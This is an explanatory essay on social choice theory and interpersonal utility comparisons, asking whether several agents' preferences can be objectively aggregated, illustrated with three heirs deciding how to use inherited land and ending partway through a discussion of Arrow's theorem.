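# Can different agents' preferences be objectively aggregated? Individuality, irreducible ethical conflict and the limits of a single ethics

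## What would it mean to aggregate preferences objectively?

Preference aggregation combines several agents' rankings of options into one ranking. Voters face the problem when they elect a candidate, economists when they judge whether a policy makes a society better off, and philosophers when they ask whether many people's moral views could together determine a moral truth. AI designers face it when they try to give one system values on behalf of many people. The formal study of preference aggregation, social choice theory, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France and took its modern form from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work in the mid-twentieth century.

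A procedure can easily turn many rankings into one, for example by drawing a name from a hat and adopting that person's ranking. People disagree about whether any procedure yields a result with authority over the people whose preferences went into it, or whether every procedure contains a choice that someone else could reasonably have made differently. The answer depends largely on what "preference" and "objective" mean, and the two sides sometimes use these words differently.

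### Preferences, utilities and profiles

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes the subjective evaluation "A prefers X to Y" from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. The ranking may rest on self-interest, taste or moral conviction. Someone who would pay to save a forest she will never visit has a preference in the same sense as someone who prefers tea to coffee.

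Theorists usually assume that an agent's preferences are complete (she prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z). Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because a person may be unable to say, even after more reflection, whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when they cannot be measured in a common unit.

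A utility function assigns numbers to options to represent one agent's preferences. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, which they used to explain preferences. Modern theorists instead start with the preferences and build the numbers to fit them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to do this for an agent who can also rank lotteries, meaning options that deliver different outcomes with known probabilities. If her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence, then there is a function *u* such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of *u*.

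One can build an agent's utility function *u* by assigning 1 to her best option and 0 to her worst. The utility of any option in between is the probability *p* at which she is indifferent between having that option for certain and taking a lottery that yields the best option with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The choice of 1 and 0 is a convention, since any function *a·u + b*, with *a* greater than zero, represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures.

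A profile is a list of every agent's preferences over the same options. An aggregation rule assigns to each profile a single ranking or scoring of the options, called the aggregated value function. Most theorists require such a rule to satisfy at least the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, the aggregate must rank x above y.

### Three heirs and one piece of land

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora jointly inherit a piece of land. They can use it as a farm, a wood or a shrine, but only one of these. Their utilities for each use are:

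| | Farm | Wood | Shrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cora | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Ana ranks the farm first, then the wood, then the shrine. Her 0.55 for the wood means that she is indifferent between getting it for certain and a lottery with a 55 per cent chance of the farm and a 45 per cent chance of the shrine. Ben ranks the wood first and only slightly prefers the shrine to the farm. He would give up a certain shrine for a gamble between the wood and the farm if the wood's chance were above 10 per cent. Cora ranks the shrine first and the wood last, with the farm halfway between them.

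Each row runs from 0 to 1 only because whoever drew up the table chose that scale. Ana's row could just as well read 13, 8.5 and 3 and represent the same preferences. So the 1 under "Farm" in Ana's row and the 1 under "Shrine" in Cora's mean only "her first choice". The table would look the same even if losing the shrine would devastate Cora while losing the farm would only mildly annoy Ana.

### Interests, votes and moral facts

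Before anyone picks a rule for the heirs, they have to decide what the aggregation is for. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2016) distinguishes three problems that share a formal structure but have quite different justifications.

Interest aggregation is the attempt to rank options morally by how well people's lives go. It rests on two normative premises. The first is that one option is morally better than another if everyone is at least as well off with it and some people are better off. The second is that a person is better off with what she would prefer if she were rational, well informed and self-interested. Adler calls this correction of raw preferences "laundering". Without it the second premise would be implausible, since people often want things that do them no good.

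Designing a voting rule requires neither premise. A group has to make a decision, its members rank the options, and the designer wants a rule under which an option that every voter prefers to a rival beats that rival. It does not matter whether voters base their rankings on their own welfare or on the will of God. Almost every moral theory allows some decisions to be made by vote, so people who agree on little else can accept a voting rule.

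Moral aggregation is the least familiar and most ambitious of Adler's problems. It arises from "ideal-advisor" theories in metaethics, the study of what moral facts are. These theories hold that moral facts consist in what a community of advisors would prefer under ideal conditions. Roderick Firth's 1952 version takes "x is right" to mean that any ideal observer would approve of x. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, has unlimited imagination, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. If the community has only one member, such as God, there is nothing to aggregate, but if it has many, the theorist must either show that the advisors would all agree or explain what the moral facts are when they do not. Adler requires the advisors' preferences to be impartial as well as rational and well informed, whereas for interest aggregation he wants self-interested preferences.

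The same three heirs therefore supply different profiles for different purposes. Suppose Cora wants the shrine because she thinks the dead are owed one. In a vote, her ranking counts as she casts it. If interests are being aggregated, it may count for little, because a shrine might not improve her own life. If moral preferences are being aggregated, it counts if she would keep it after considering the matter impartially and with full information. Saying that someone has "aggregated the heirs' preferences" doesn't specify which of these was done, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to another. For instance, a voting rule isn't meant to reveal what is morally best, so failing to reveal it is no objection to the rule.

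### Three senses of "objective"

Many philosophers call a claim objective when it is true whatever anyone wants. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, calls this attitude-independence and gives the example that the Earth revolves around the sun regardless of what any agent thinks or feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the example of a diamond, which consists of carbon even if we all believe otherwise but is worth $1000 only because of what we think it is worth.

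Aggregating preferences does not by itself make the resulting value function objective in this sense. If the heirs' wants change, the output of any rule that responds to them may change too. The function could still match an attitude-independent truth, as a jury's verdict can match the facts of a crime. Condorcet proved that if jurors are equally reliable, judge independently, and are each more likely than not to be right, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero. Someone could treat moral preferences as verdicts of this sort, but the preferences would then be evidence about a truth that exists without them, and the theorem assumes that there is such a truth.

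Economists tend to have a different standard in mind, on which the agents' preferences determine the result and the aggregator adds no arbitrary choice of her own. Hopster quotes Amartya Sen's phrase for roughly this kind of objectivity, a "view of no one in particular", but finds it too thin because it leaves open what would make a judgement objective. The standard is also hard to meet, because there are so many possible rules. Three heirs who each rank three uses without ties can produce 216 profiles. For each profile, a rule may return any of 13 rankings, counting those with ties, so there are 13 to the power of 216 possible rules, a number with 241 digits.

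An aggregator needs constraints to pick one of these without arbitrariness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out in a similar count. Sometimes only one method satisfies the constraints. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions: it accepts every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when a voter changes her mind, so that a single switch breaks a tie. But these conditions aren't appropriate in every setting. A criminal court that demands a supermajority for conviction deliberately treats the two verdicts unequally because it presumes innocence. With three or more options, Arrow's theorem shows that no method meets a comparably modest list of conditions.

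The most demanding standard is that a result binds every rational agent, so that anyone who rejects it has reasoned badly or lacks information. Michael Smith, one of the ideal-advisor theorists Adler discusses, holds that an act is right or wrong according to what we would all desire if our desires were maximally informed, coherent and unified. Hopster's proposal, standpoint-invariance, is close to this standard. Hopster holds that a moral judgement is objective if it holds from every standpoint, even though agents' attitudes make it true.

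A method can satisfy one of these standards and miss the others. Under May's conditions, a majority vote between a farm and a wood involves no arbitrary choice, but the losing voter makes no error by keeping her preference, and the result would have been different had people wanted different things. If Smith's theory is right, its verdicts bind every rational agent but still depend on attitudes, namely idealised ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism gives the hypothetical example of someone who believes that different castes have different duties and that this is just how the universe is. Such duties would be independent of attitudes, but no single ranking of actions would bind the members of every caste.

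The confusion has affected research on what ordinary people believe. In the experiments that Hopster reviews, psychologists describe a disagreement and ask whether one of the two parties must be mistaken. They count a "yes" as belief in objectivity. In a study by Wright and colleagues (2013), most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective in only 15 per cent of cases, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. This suggests that people do not treat all moral issues alike. However, the question tests whether they think one answer holds for everybody, not whether they think it holds regardless of what anybody wants. The Stanford entry on anti-realism makes this criticism of many such studies.

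### The sceptical argument

With these terms in hand, the case against objective aggregation can go into numbered steps.

1. Agents are separate sources of ends. Each has aims of her own, and there is no larger agent of whom they are the parts.
2. Rationality does not force the same ends on all of them. Two people can be informed, consistent and clear-headed and still want different things.
3. No neutral exchange rate links one agent's ends to another's.
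4. Some conflicts concern things that the parties cannot share or split.
5. Therefore some ethical questions have no objective agreement.
6. Therefore a single value function that answers those questions takes a side on them.

The heirs' case shows how the steps fit together. The land cannot be farm, wood and shrine at once, so somebody must give up their first choice (premise 4). Better reasoning need not remove the conflict (premise 2). Nor can it be settled by weighing Ana's loss against Cora's as one person weighs her own competing wishes, because they are not one person (premise 1) and there is no scale common to them both (premise 3). If a value function still ranks the farm first, that ranking comes from something other than the heirs' preferences or the requirements of reason.

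The argument concerns only some ethical questions and is compatible with wide agreement on the rest. Step 6 applies only to a function that ranks the disputed options. A rule could instead leave options unranked wherever people disagree, and such a rule has a special standing in Adler's analysis of moral preferences. Ana, Ben and Cora disagree about every pair of uses for their land, so this rule would not rank any of the uses. For "objective" in step 5, the premises bear on whether agents' preferences fix an answer without arbitrary choice and whether every rational agent must accept it. They do not address whether there is a moral truth that holds whatever anyone wants.

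Moral realists can therefore accept all four premises and reject the conclusion sceptics often draw from them. If there is an attitude-independent fact about what the heirs ought to do, their failure to agree does not disprove it. A correct ranking of the options would favour the side that was right. But the realist must then concede that the ranking's authority would come from its truth, and that aggregation would be at best a way of finding it.

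The other opponents each dispute one premise. Some utilitarians dispute the first. They accept that Ana and Cora are two people but deny that this matters to the sum, because they think satisfaction is worth the same whoever has it.

Smith and many philosophers in the Kantian tradition deny the second. Smith argues, as Adler quotes him, that if what is desirable were relative to each person, it would depend on the desires she happened to start with. Which desires those were is an "entirely arbitrary matter", since she might have started with others and reasoned her way to the opposite conclusion. Smith thinks that anyone who noticed this would see her supposed reasons lose their normative significance, and he concludes that real reasons must be ones on which all fully rational agents would converge. A sceptic can accept much of this, because the argument concerns what reasons would have to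 be like and does not establish that such agents would converge. If they would not, there are fewer reasons of Smith's kind than he hoped.

Premise 3 has divided economists. Arrow held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". Sen replied that a planner who ranks options by social welfare may be justified in using more than people's rankings, including measurements of welfare that are comparable between people. Such measurements would make it possible to maximise total utility by voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) showed that a vote between two options does this if each person's weight is proportional to her stake, meaning the difference in utility that the choice makes to her. This requires no judgement beyond the aim of maximising the total, but the weights make sense only if one unit measures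 everybody's stakes. The disagreement between Arrow and Sen also fits Adler's distinction. Limiting an aggregator to rankings is easier to defend when she is counting votes than when she is assessing welfare, so premise 3 could be sound for voting but false for welfare assessment.

A more practical objection to premise 4 is that people who seem to be fighting over something indivisible can often take turns, pay each other off or toss a coin. Many real quarrels do end this way, but the premise requires only that some cannot. The heirs could hardly take turns, because a wood takes decades to grow, and Cora may regard money for the shrine as an insult. They might all accept a lottery, which would divide the chances among them. That would be agreement of a kind, though each could keep the same view throughout about how the land ought to be used.

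## Can the strength of one person's preference be measured against another's?

To add up the heirs' utilities, an aggregator needs all three rows of their table in the same unit, but each row has its own arbitrary scale. The sceptic denies that there is a neutral way to convert one person's units into another's, so anyone who defends the sum has to explain what could make one choice of units correct.

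### Why the units are arbitrary

Replacing Ana's utility function *u* with *a·u + b*, where *a* is positive, does not change her preferences. A lottery with expected utility *E* now has expected utility *aE + b*, which rises with *E*, so she ranks lotteries in the same order. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation.

No other kind of change yields a function whose expected values match her ranking. Let *v* be any function that does match it. Since Ana is indifferent between the wood and her 55:45 lottery over the farm and the shrine, *v* must give them equal values:

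*v*(wood) = 0.55·*v*(farm) + 0.45·*v*(shrine) = *v*(shrine) + 0.55·[*v*(farm) − *v*(shrine)].

The same reasoning works for any other option, with its own probability in place of 0.55. So *v* equals *a·u + b*, where *a* is *v*(farm) − *v*(shrine) and *b* is *v*(shrine). For the alternative row of 13, 8.5 and 3, *a* is 10 and *b* is 3.

Changing the scale does not alter the ratios between one person's own steps. On either scale, Ana's step from shrine to wood is 55/45 times her step from wood to farm. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, Sevilla (2009) points out that reading this as a ratio of gains in well-being requires Bernoulli's hypothesis, the assumption that she chooses among gambles so as to maximise her expected well-being. If Ana dislikes risk itself, her 0.55 partly reflects caution. Even with the assumption, the construction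 does not relate the size of her steps to the size of Ben's.

Suppose the aggregator now rescales each heir's utilities and adds them. The *b*'s add the same amount to every option's total and never affect which option wins. The *a*'s do affect it, because the ratio between two people's *a*'s is the rate at which the aggregator trades one person's gains for the other's. Even Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which derives a weighted sum from axioms of rational choice, leaves these weights open. Four ways of setting them give the heirs three different results:

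| Scaling | Farm | Wood | Shrine | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each heir from 0 to 1 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.10 | Wood |
| Lowest utility 0, each heir's utilities adding up to 1 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 0.76 | Wood |
| Each heir's utilities divided by their standard deviation | 3.67 | 3.57 | 2.67 | Farm |
| Each heir from 0 to 1, then Cora's unit tripled | 2.50 | 1.55 | 3.10 | Shrine |

The standard deviation measures how far a person's utilities typically lie from their average. It is about 0.41 for Ana and Cora and 0.45 for Ben. Dividing each person's utilities by it therefore makes a unit of Ben's utility count about a tenth less relative to Ana's and Cora's, which is enough for the wood to lose its narrow lead.

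Multiplying Cora's utilities by *k* and leaving Ana's and Ben's unchanged gives totals of 1 + 0.5*k* for the farm, 1.55 for the wood and 0.1 + *k* for the shrine. The wood wins when *k* is below 1.1, the farm when it is between 1.1 and 1.8, and the shrine when it is above 1.8. Cora's preferences are the same at every positive value of *k*. Some bargaining solutions give the same outcome whatever units people use, but an aggregator who wants the largest total has to choose *k* on some basis other than those preferences.

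### Robbins's scepticism

The economist William Stanley Jevons thought that the strength of one person's feelings could not be measured against another's. For all anyone knows, he wrote, one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and if the difference were the same for every feeling, nobody would ever discover it. Lionel Robbins made the point influential in 1932. He argued that introspection doesn't let one person measure what goes on in another's mind, so there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people".

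According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, welfare economists from Edgeworth to Pigou relied on such comparisons without much worry until Robbins pointed out that they involved ethical judgements. Many economists then judged policies by a version of the Pareto principle, by which a change improves social welfare only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This principle can't rank any two uses for the heirs, because they disagree about every pair.

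Robbins's conclusion is hard to accept. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, begin from the observation that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the gap between them was larger than the gap between a child with an extra scoop of ice cream and a child without one. People also use such comparisons to settle small disputes. Rossi (2006), in *Two platitudes about interpersonal comparisons*, takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which two children must share one can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve mildly prefers tomato. They agree on the chowder because both accept that his preference is stronger.

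Rossi does not think this refutes the sceptic. The children's agreement shows that they believe their preferences are comparable in strength, but they could both be wrong. Robbins's argument also has a gap, because it concerns what one person can observe of another, and a quantity that nobody can observe directly may still exist and have effects that we can observe.

### Measuring everyone from worst to best

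In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare has a single correct scaling, which requires no access to anyone's mind. On this theory, a person is well off to the extent that the world is as she prefers it to be, whatever she feels about it. Suppose Ana and Ben each have the thing at the top of their rankings. Anyone who says Ben is better off must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, such as how pleased he is. So the tops of all rankings must count as equal, and by the same reasoning so must the bottoms. Each person's preferences among gambles then fix every point in between. The result is the zero-one rule, the first scaling in the table, which applies only to people whose rankings have a top and a bottom.

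This reasoning also counts against the rival methods. If an aggregator subtracts each heir's average score and divides by the standard deviation, Ben scores 1.41 for getting the wood and Ana scores 1.18 for getting the farm, although each gets their first choice. Hausman could fairly ask what Ben has more of than Ana.

Greaves and Lederman distinguish a narrow version of the rule, which finds the top and bottom among the available options, from a broad one, which finds them among all conceivable options. The narrow version has a flaw, because adding an option that nobody wants can change how the others rank. Suppose someone suggests turning the heirs' land into a quarry. Ana thinks this exactly as bad as the shrine, and Cora as bad as the wood. Ben loathes the idea so much that he would be indifferent between the farm and an even gamble between the wood and the quarry. His scale now has to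 extend down to the quarry, which moves the farm up to 0.5 and the shrine to 0.55. The new totals are 2.0 for the farm and 1.55 each for the wood and the shrine, so the farm has overtaken the wood.

Hausman means the broad version, which avoids the quarry problem but has others. Greaves and Lederman doubt that "possible" is defined precisely enough to determine what belongs on the list. The rule also favours people with modest imaginations, because if someone can picture extraordinary bliss, the top of her scale is higher and her actual life falls further below it. Sevilla imagines two people who both have their best choice, one depressed and the other happy. The zero-one rule counts them as equally well off, so a defender of the rule has to hold that the depression is irrelevant.

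Hausman accepts that the rule gives implausible results, but he blames the theory of welfare that leads to it. He argues that if well-being were preference satisfaction, the rule's comparisons would be correct, so since they are unacceptable, well-being must be something else. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a reply to Hausman's article of the same name, Weintraub denies that he has shown the rule to be the only candidate. She adds that if a conception of well-being is untenable whenever it fails to allow ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible conceptions face the same objection. That seems right at least for the view that well-being is pleasure, since Jevons thought nobody could compare different people's pleasures.

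The more important limit for the heirs is that Hausman's rule compares how fully people's preferences are satisfied, not how much things matter to them. Adam and Eve compared how much the soup mattered to each of them when they chose the chowder. Someone who thinks that the shrine matters more to Cora than the farm does to Ana is making the same kind of comparison, not claiming that Cora's ranking has a higher top, and the zero-one rule can't represent that comparison.

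### Similar people and hidden differences

Strength of preference might show in behaviour other than choice, and Harsanyi (1955) relied on this possibility in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. He argued that if two people have similar preferences and react in similar ways, scientific method entitles an observer to assume that they get the same utility from similar situations. To suppose an unobservable difference between them would be a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". On this view, an aggregator with enough factual information about people can weight their utilities objectively, and she uses her own value judgements only where she lacks that information.

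List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, gives the clearest analysis of how far this gets her. He separates two doubts that Robbins's followers tended to conflate. Evidence underdetermines a claim when it fits both the claim and an incompatible rival. The claim is indeterminate if, in addition, no fact makes either one correct. List takes the distinction from the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. A linguist who hears "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", and with suitable adjustments elsewhere both translations fit everything the speaker ever does. Quine held that there was no further fact about which was right.

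To test comparisons of utility, List imagines that we know each person's full ranking of options and lotteries and can measure some bodily response, perhaps a facial expression or a pattern of neural activity, that grows with the size of a gain. This is far better evidence than anyone has. Suppose Cora responds just as strongly to a switch from wood to farm as Ana does to a switch from shrine to farm. Cora's switch covers half of her scale and Ana's covers all of hers, so equal responses suggest that Cora's unit is twice as large as Ana's. With *k* at 2 and Ben's scale unchanged, the shrine wins by 2.1 to 2.0.

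However, a sceptic can keep *k* at 1 and explain the same observations by saying that Cora responds more visibly for each unit of utility. Collecting more responses won't settle the matter, because the sceptic can adjust the conversion rate again. We can rule out the sceptic's explanation only by assuming that utility turns into visible responses in the same way in everybody. List shows that this assumption, combined with the right evidence, does fix the comparisons, but the evidence can't establish the assumption itself.

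Harsanyi would say that good science requires the assumption anyway. Rossi compares Harsanyi's theory, on which people who behave alike have equally strong preferences, with one on which the strengths differ and a third that makes no claim either way. He argues that all three explain behaviour equally well, because Ana's choices are caused by how strong her preferences are relative to each other, not relative to Cora's. Harsanyi's theory is more parsimonious than the one that posits hidden differences, but the third arguably assumes less still. Comparability does make joint decisions simpler, but Rossi thinks we value this only because the decisions seem fair, which makes the justification a moral one.

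Rossi's argument is strongest if choices are the only thing to explain. It is weaker if the intensity of an attitude is a brain state, because strength could then be as physical as body temperature and have its own effects. Sevilla proposes to base comparisons between people on a correspondence between types of mental state and types of brain state. He still has to assume that the correspondence is the same in everyone. That is a modest assumption by ordinary standards, since anyone who rejects it should also doubt whether a stranger's burn hurts about as much as their own.

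Another difficulty seems more serious for the heirs, because Harsanyi's principle works best for people who are alike, and they are not. Ana may want the farm because she enjoys farming, while Cora believes that the dead are owed a shrine. Cora could hold such a conviction firmly but calmly, so even a brain scan that compared their feelings perfectly might not show how strong their preferences are.

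### Rates set by judgement or custom

List concludes that comparisons are possible even if the evidence doesn't determine them. The evidence also leaves translators a choice of schemes, but they can still translate because established conventions settle which one they use. List offers a second method, which doesn't rely on bodily responses. An aggregator can pick two morally significant states, such as destitution and a comfortable life, and stipulate that moving from one to the other is an equal gain for everybody. The aggregator can then use each person's preferences among gambles to place their other preferences on the same scale.

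Suppose Ana, who lives comfortably, would accept at most a 2 per cent risk of destitution to get the farm instead of the shrine, while Cora would accept at most 6 per cent to get the shrine instead of the wood. On List's yardstick, Cora's unit is then about three times Ana's, and if Ben resembles Ana, the shrine ranks first.

This gives the tripling in the table a meaning and a better justification than an arbitrary choice of scale. But Cora might accept the larger risk because she has little fear of poverty. The measure would then overstate how much she cares about the shrine, and Ana could reasonably object to it. List mentions a refinement that lets the two reference states differ from person to person, but someone would then have to decide which of Cora's possible lives matches Ana's comfortable one, which is itself an interpersonal comparison.

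List is right that such a stipulation need not be arbitrary, since people can give reasons for it. A sceptic about objective aggregation can agree and point out that those reasons are moral. If the heirs disagree about what counts as deprivation, or about whether it is equally bad for everyone, they will disagree about the rate.

In the economist Ken Binmore's theory, the rate for comparing the strength of different people's preferences comes from their society's customs. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) treats fairness norms as a product of evolution that lets people coordinate without a fight, for instance over who speaks next or who gets the last parking space. The norms work as if people asked what they would agree to without knowing which of them they were going to be. To answer, people must judge whether it is better to be Adam in one situation or Eve in another. Harsanyi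 showed that, under mild conditions, such judgements reduce to one number, the rate at which Adam's units trade against Eve's. Binmore proposes that people acquire this rate through social evolution, much as they acquire the rest of their fairness norms.

This would explain why Adam and Eve, who grew up in one household and learned the same standard, settle on the chowder so easily. It would also explain why the standard feels like a fact. Binmore holds that different norms would have seemed just as solidly founded if history had given us those instead. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009), he agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have little content if comparisons were impossible, so he is not a sceptic in Robbins's sense.

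But a rate of this kind is valid only within the society that uses it. Binmore suspects that no universal principles lie behind the social contracts that followed the invention of agriculture, and he thinks that fairness evolved to balance power rather than to replace it. Two societies could therefore use different rates to compare the same people's interests, and neither would be mistaken. The inherited rate might even favour a group that had always got its way.

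### Being Ana with the farm

Harsanyi also used extended preferences to put different people's preferences on one scale. An ordinary preference compares states of the world, such as the land being a farm or a wood, while an extended preference compares positions within those states, such as being Ana with the farm or being Ben with the wood. Being Ana includes having her tastes and beliefs. With three heirs and three possible uses of the land, there are nine positions. Anyone who can rank all nine, and lotteries over them, has a single utility function that covers Ana, Ben and Cora in the same unit.

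This works well if everybody's extended preferences are the same. In Harsanyi's proposal, as Adler (2014) describes it in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, a spectator imagines herself in each person's shoes, and Harsanyi supposed that all spectators would arrive at a common ranking. Adler keeps the idea of extended preferences but thinks Harsanyi's version has several flaws. Spectators might rank lives differently. Ana, for example, may believe that the dead are owed nothing. She can fully understand what the shrine would mean to Cora and still prefer being herself with the farm to being someone who devotes her life to a mistake. Cora may have the opposite preference for a similar reason.

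People's extended preferences can differ, so these also need to be aggregated. Adler cautiously proposed that one position is at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences agree that it is. Greaves and Lederman object that in any medium-sized country some informed and consistent person will regard education as bad. The rule then no longer ranks a life with more education above an otherwise identical life with less. Because other people will have unusual views about health, pleasure or wealth, the rule leaves almost every pair of positions unranked, and the theory no longer accounts for the comparisons it was meant to explain, including Queen Victoria's.

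Greaves and Lederman also prove that the same problem affects any rule that meets a few conditions. Every position must be at least as good as itself, and if everybody strictly prefers one position to another, it must be better. "Strictly better off than" must be transitive. The rule must treat individuals alike and rank any two positions using only people's preferences between those two. Provided that rational people's preferences can vary enough, any one person's strict preference for x over y is then enough to prevent y from ranking above x. They call rules that give everyone this veto "spineless". Arrow's theorem requires the final ranking to be complete, but theirs doesn't, so leaving a few hard cases unranked doesn't avoid the result.

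Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the ranking of two positions depends only on people's preferences between those two. The Borda count, which awards points for places in each ranking, violates this condition. But they see little use for it here, because anyone willing to compare people by places in a ranking could have done so with ordinary preferences. They find a relative of the Kemeny-Young rule more promising. The Kemeny-Young rule chooses the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's rankings.

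This may settle little in the case of the heirs. Suppose Ana would most like to be herself with the farm, then Ben with the wood, then Cora with the shrine. Ben ranks his own position first, Cora's second and Ana's third, while Cora ranks hers first, Ana's second and Ben's third. The Kemeny-Young rule then produces a three-way tie between Ana's, Ben's and Cora's own rankings, so the aggregator must decide whose ranking to adopt before finding out whose preference is stronger.

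*Objective Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1995) shows that people's conflicting comparisons are hard to merge into one set. If the comparisons cover only levels and differences of utility, any method that satisfies a mild set of restrictions must be dictatorial, meaning that one person's comparisons prevail. A non-dictatorial method is possible if ratios of utility are also meaningful. Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences fail for other reasons as well. Even setting those aside, Harsanyi's proposal yields an objective rate only if informed spectators would agree.

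### Rough comparisons

An aggregator may not need an exact rate for comparing people's preferences. Sen suggested using a range of weights and ranking one option above another whenever every weight in the range gives that result. Pivato's *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2009) develops a similar compromise between precise comparisons and none at all.

Whether the heirs can agree on which use has the largest total depends on how widely the estimates vary. If Ana and Ben keep their original scales and everyone involved puts Cora's multiplier between 1.2 and 1.7, the farm has the largest total on every estimate, even if they disagree about the exact figure or whether there is one. But if the estimates run from 1 to 2, the wood has the largest total at the bottom of the range, the farm in the middle and the shrine at the top.

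## What do the aggregation theorems prove?

An aggregator who can't find a rate for trading Ana's gains against Cora's might count votes instead. That requires only rankings, and each heir has ranked the three uses of the land.

### The heirs' vote goes round in a circle

Ana ranks the uses farm, wood, shrine; Ben ranks them wood, shrine, farm; and Cora ranks them shrine, farm, wood. If they vote on two uses at a time, the farm beats the wood by two to one, because Ana and Cora prefer it. The wood beats the shrine by two to one, with votes from Ana and Ben, and the shrine beats the farm by two to one, with votes from Ben and Cora. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each heir's ranking is consistent. Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785.

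Because of the cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the heirs first choose between farm and wood and then vote between the winner and the shrine, the shrine wins. Starting with wood against shrine leads to the farm, and starting with shrine against farm leads to the wood.

The Borda count avoids cycles. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, each use of the land gets six points, so the three uses tie.

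No other way of counting the same rankings would break the tie fairly. Replacing "farm" with "wood", "wood" with "shrine" and "shrine" with "farm" throughout the profile turns Ana's ranking into Ben's, Ben's into Cora's and Cora's into Ana's, so the profile still contains the same three rankings. A rule that treats people alike must therefore return the same result as before, and if it also treats options alike, that result must match the old one with the names replaced. If the result has to be a complete ranking, only a three-way tie meets both requirements.

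Profiles like this one are fairly unusual in small groups. Three heirs can produce 216 profiles without ties, and 12 of them, or one in eighteen, lead to a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice, the proportion grows with the number of voters and options, so cycles would be common in large electorates if every profile were equally likely. Real preferences are not spread so evenly, and even small systematic departures can make cycles much rarer.

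### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda each studied particular voting methods. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings.
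2. Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person such that, in every profile and for every pair of options, the rule ranks x above y whenever she strictly prefers x to y.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone's preferences between x and y are the same in two profiles, the rule ranks x and y the same way in both.

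Arrow proved that with more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the social ordering condition, and the Borda count fails only independence.

The usual proof starts from decisive groups. A group is decisive if the rule ranks x above y whenever all its members prefer x to y, for any x and y and whatever everyone else prefers. Weak Pareto makes the three heirs together decisive. The proof then shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group, so one of the heirs must be decisive alone.

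To see why, suppose Ana and Ben are decisive as a pair, and take the heirs' actual rankings. Ana and Ben both prefer the wood to the shrine, so the rule ranks the wood above the shrine. The ranking is complete, so it must also place the farm. If the farm is above the shrine, Ana has prevailed on that pair over both Ben and Cora. If it isn't, the shrine is at least level with the farm, so the wood, which is above the shrine, is also above the farm. Ben has then prevailed over both Ana and Cora on the wood and the farm. By independence, whoever prevailed would do so again on the same pair whatever anyone thought of the third option.

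Someone who prevails on one pair also prevails on all the others. Suppose Ana prevails on the farm against the shrine. Consider a new profile in which she ranks the farm first, the shrine second and the wood third, while Ben and Cora both put the shrine first and order the farm and the wood however they like. The rule ranks the farm above the shrine because Ana prevails there, and the shrine above the wood because everyone agrees. By transitivity, it ranks the farm above the wood. This holds however Ben and Cora order the farm and the wood, and by independence it can't depend on where anyone ranks the shrine, so Ana's preference for the farm over the wood is always enough. Similar steps show that her preference decides every other pair, which makes her a dictator.

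The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Many others have concluded that at least one of the theorem's conditions is too demanding. Hardly anyone rejects weak Pareto, although Sen showed that it can conflict with individual rights.

### Preferences that line up

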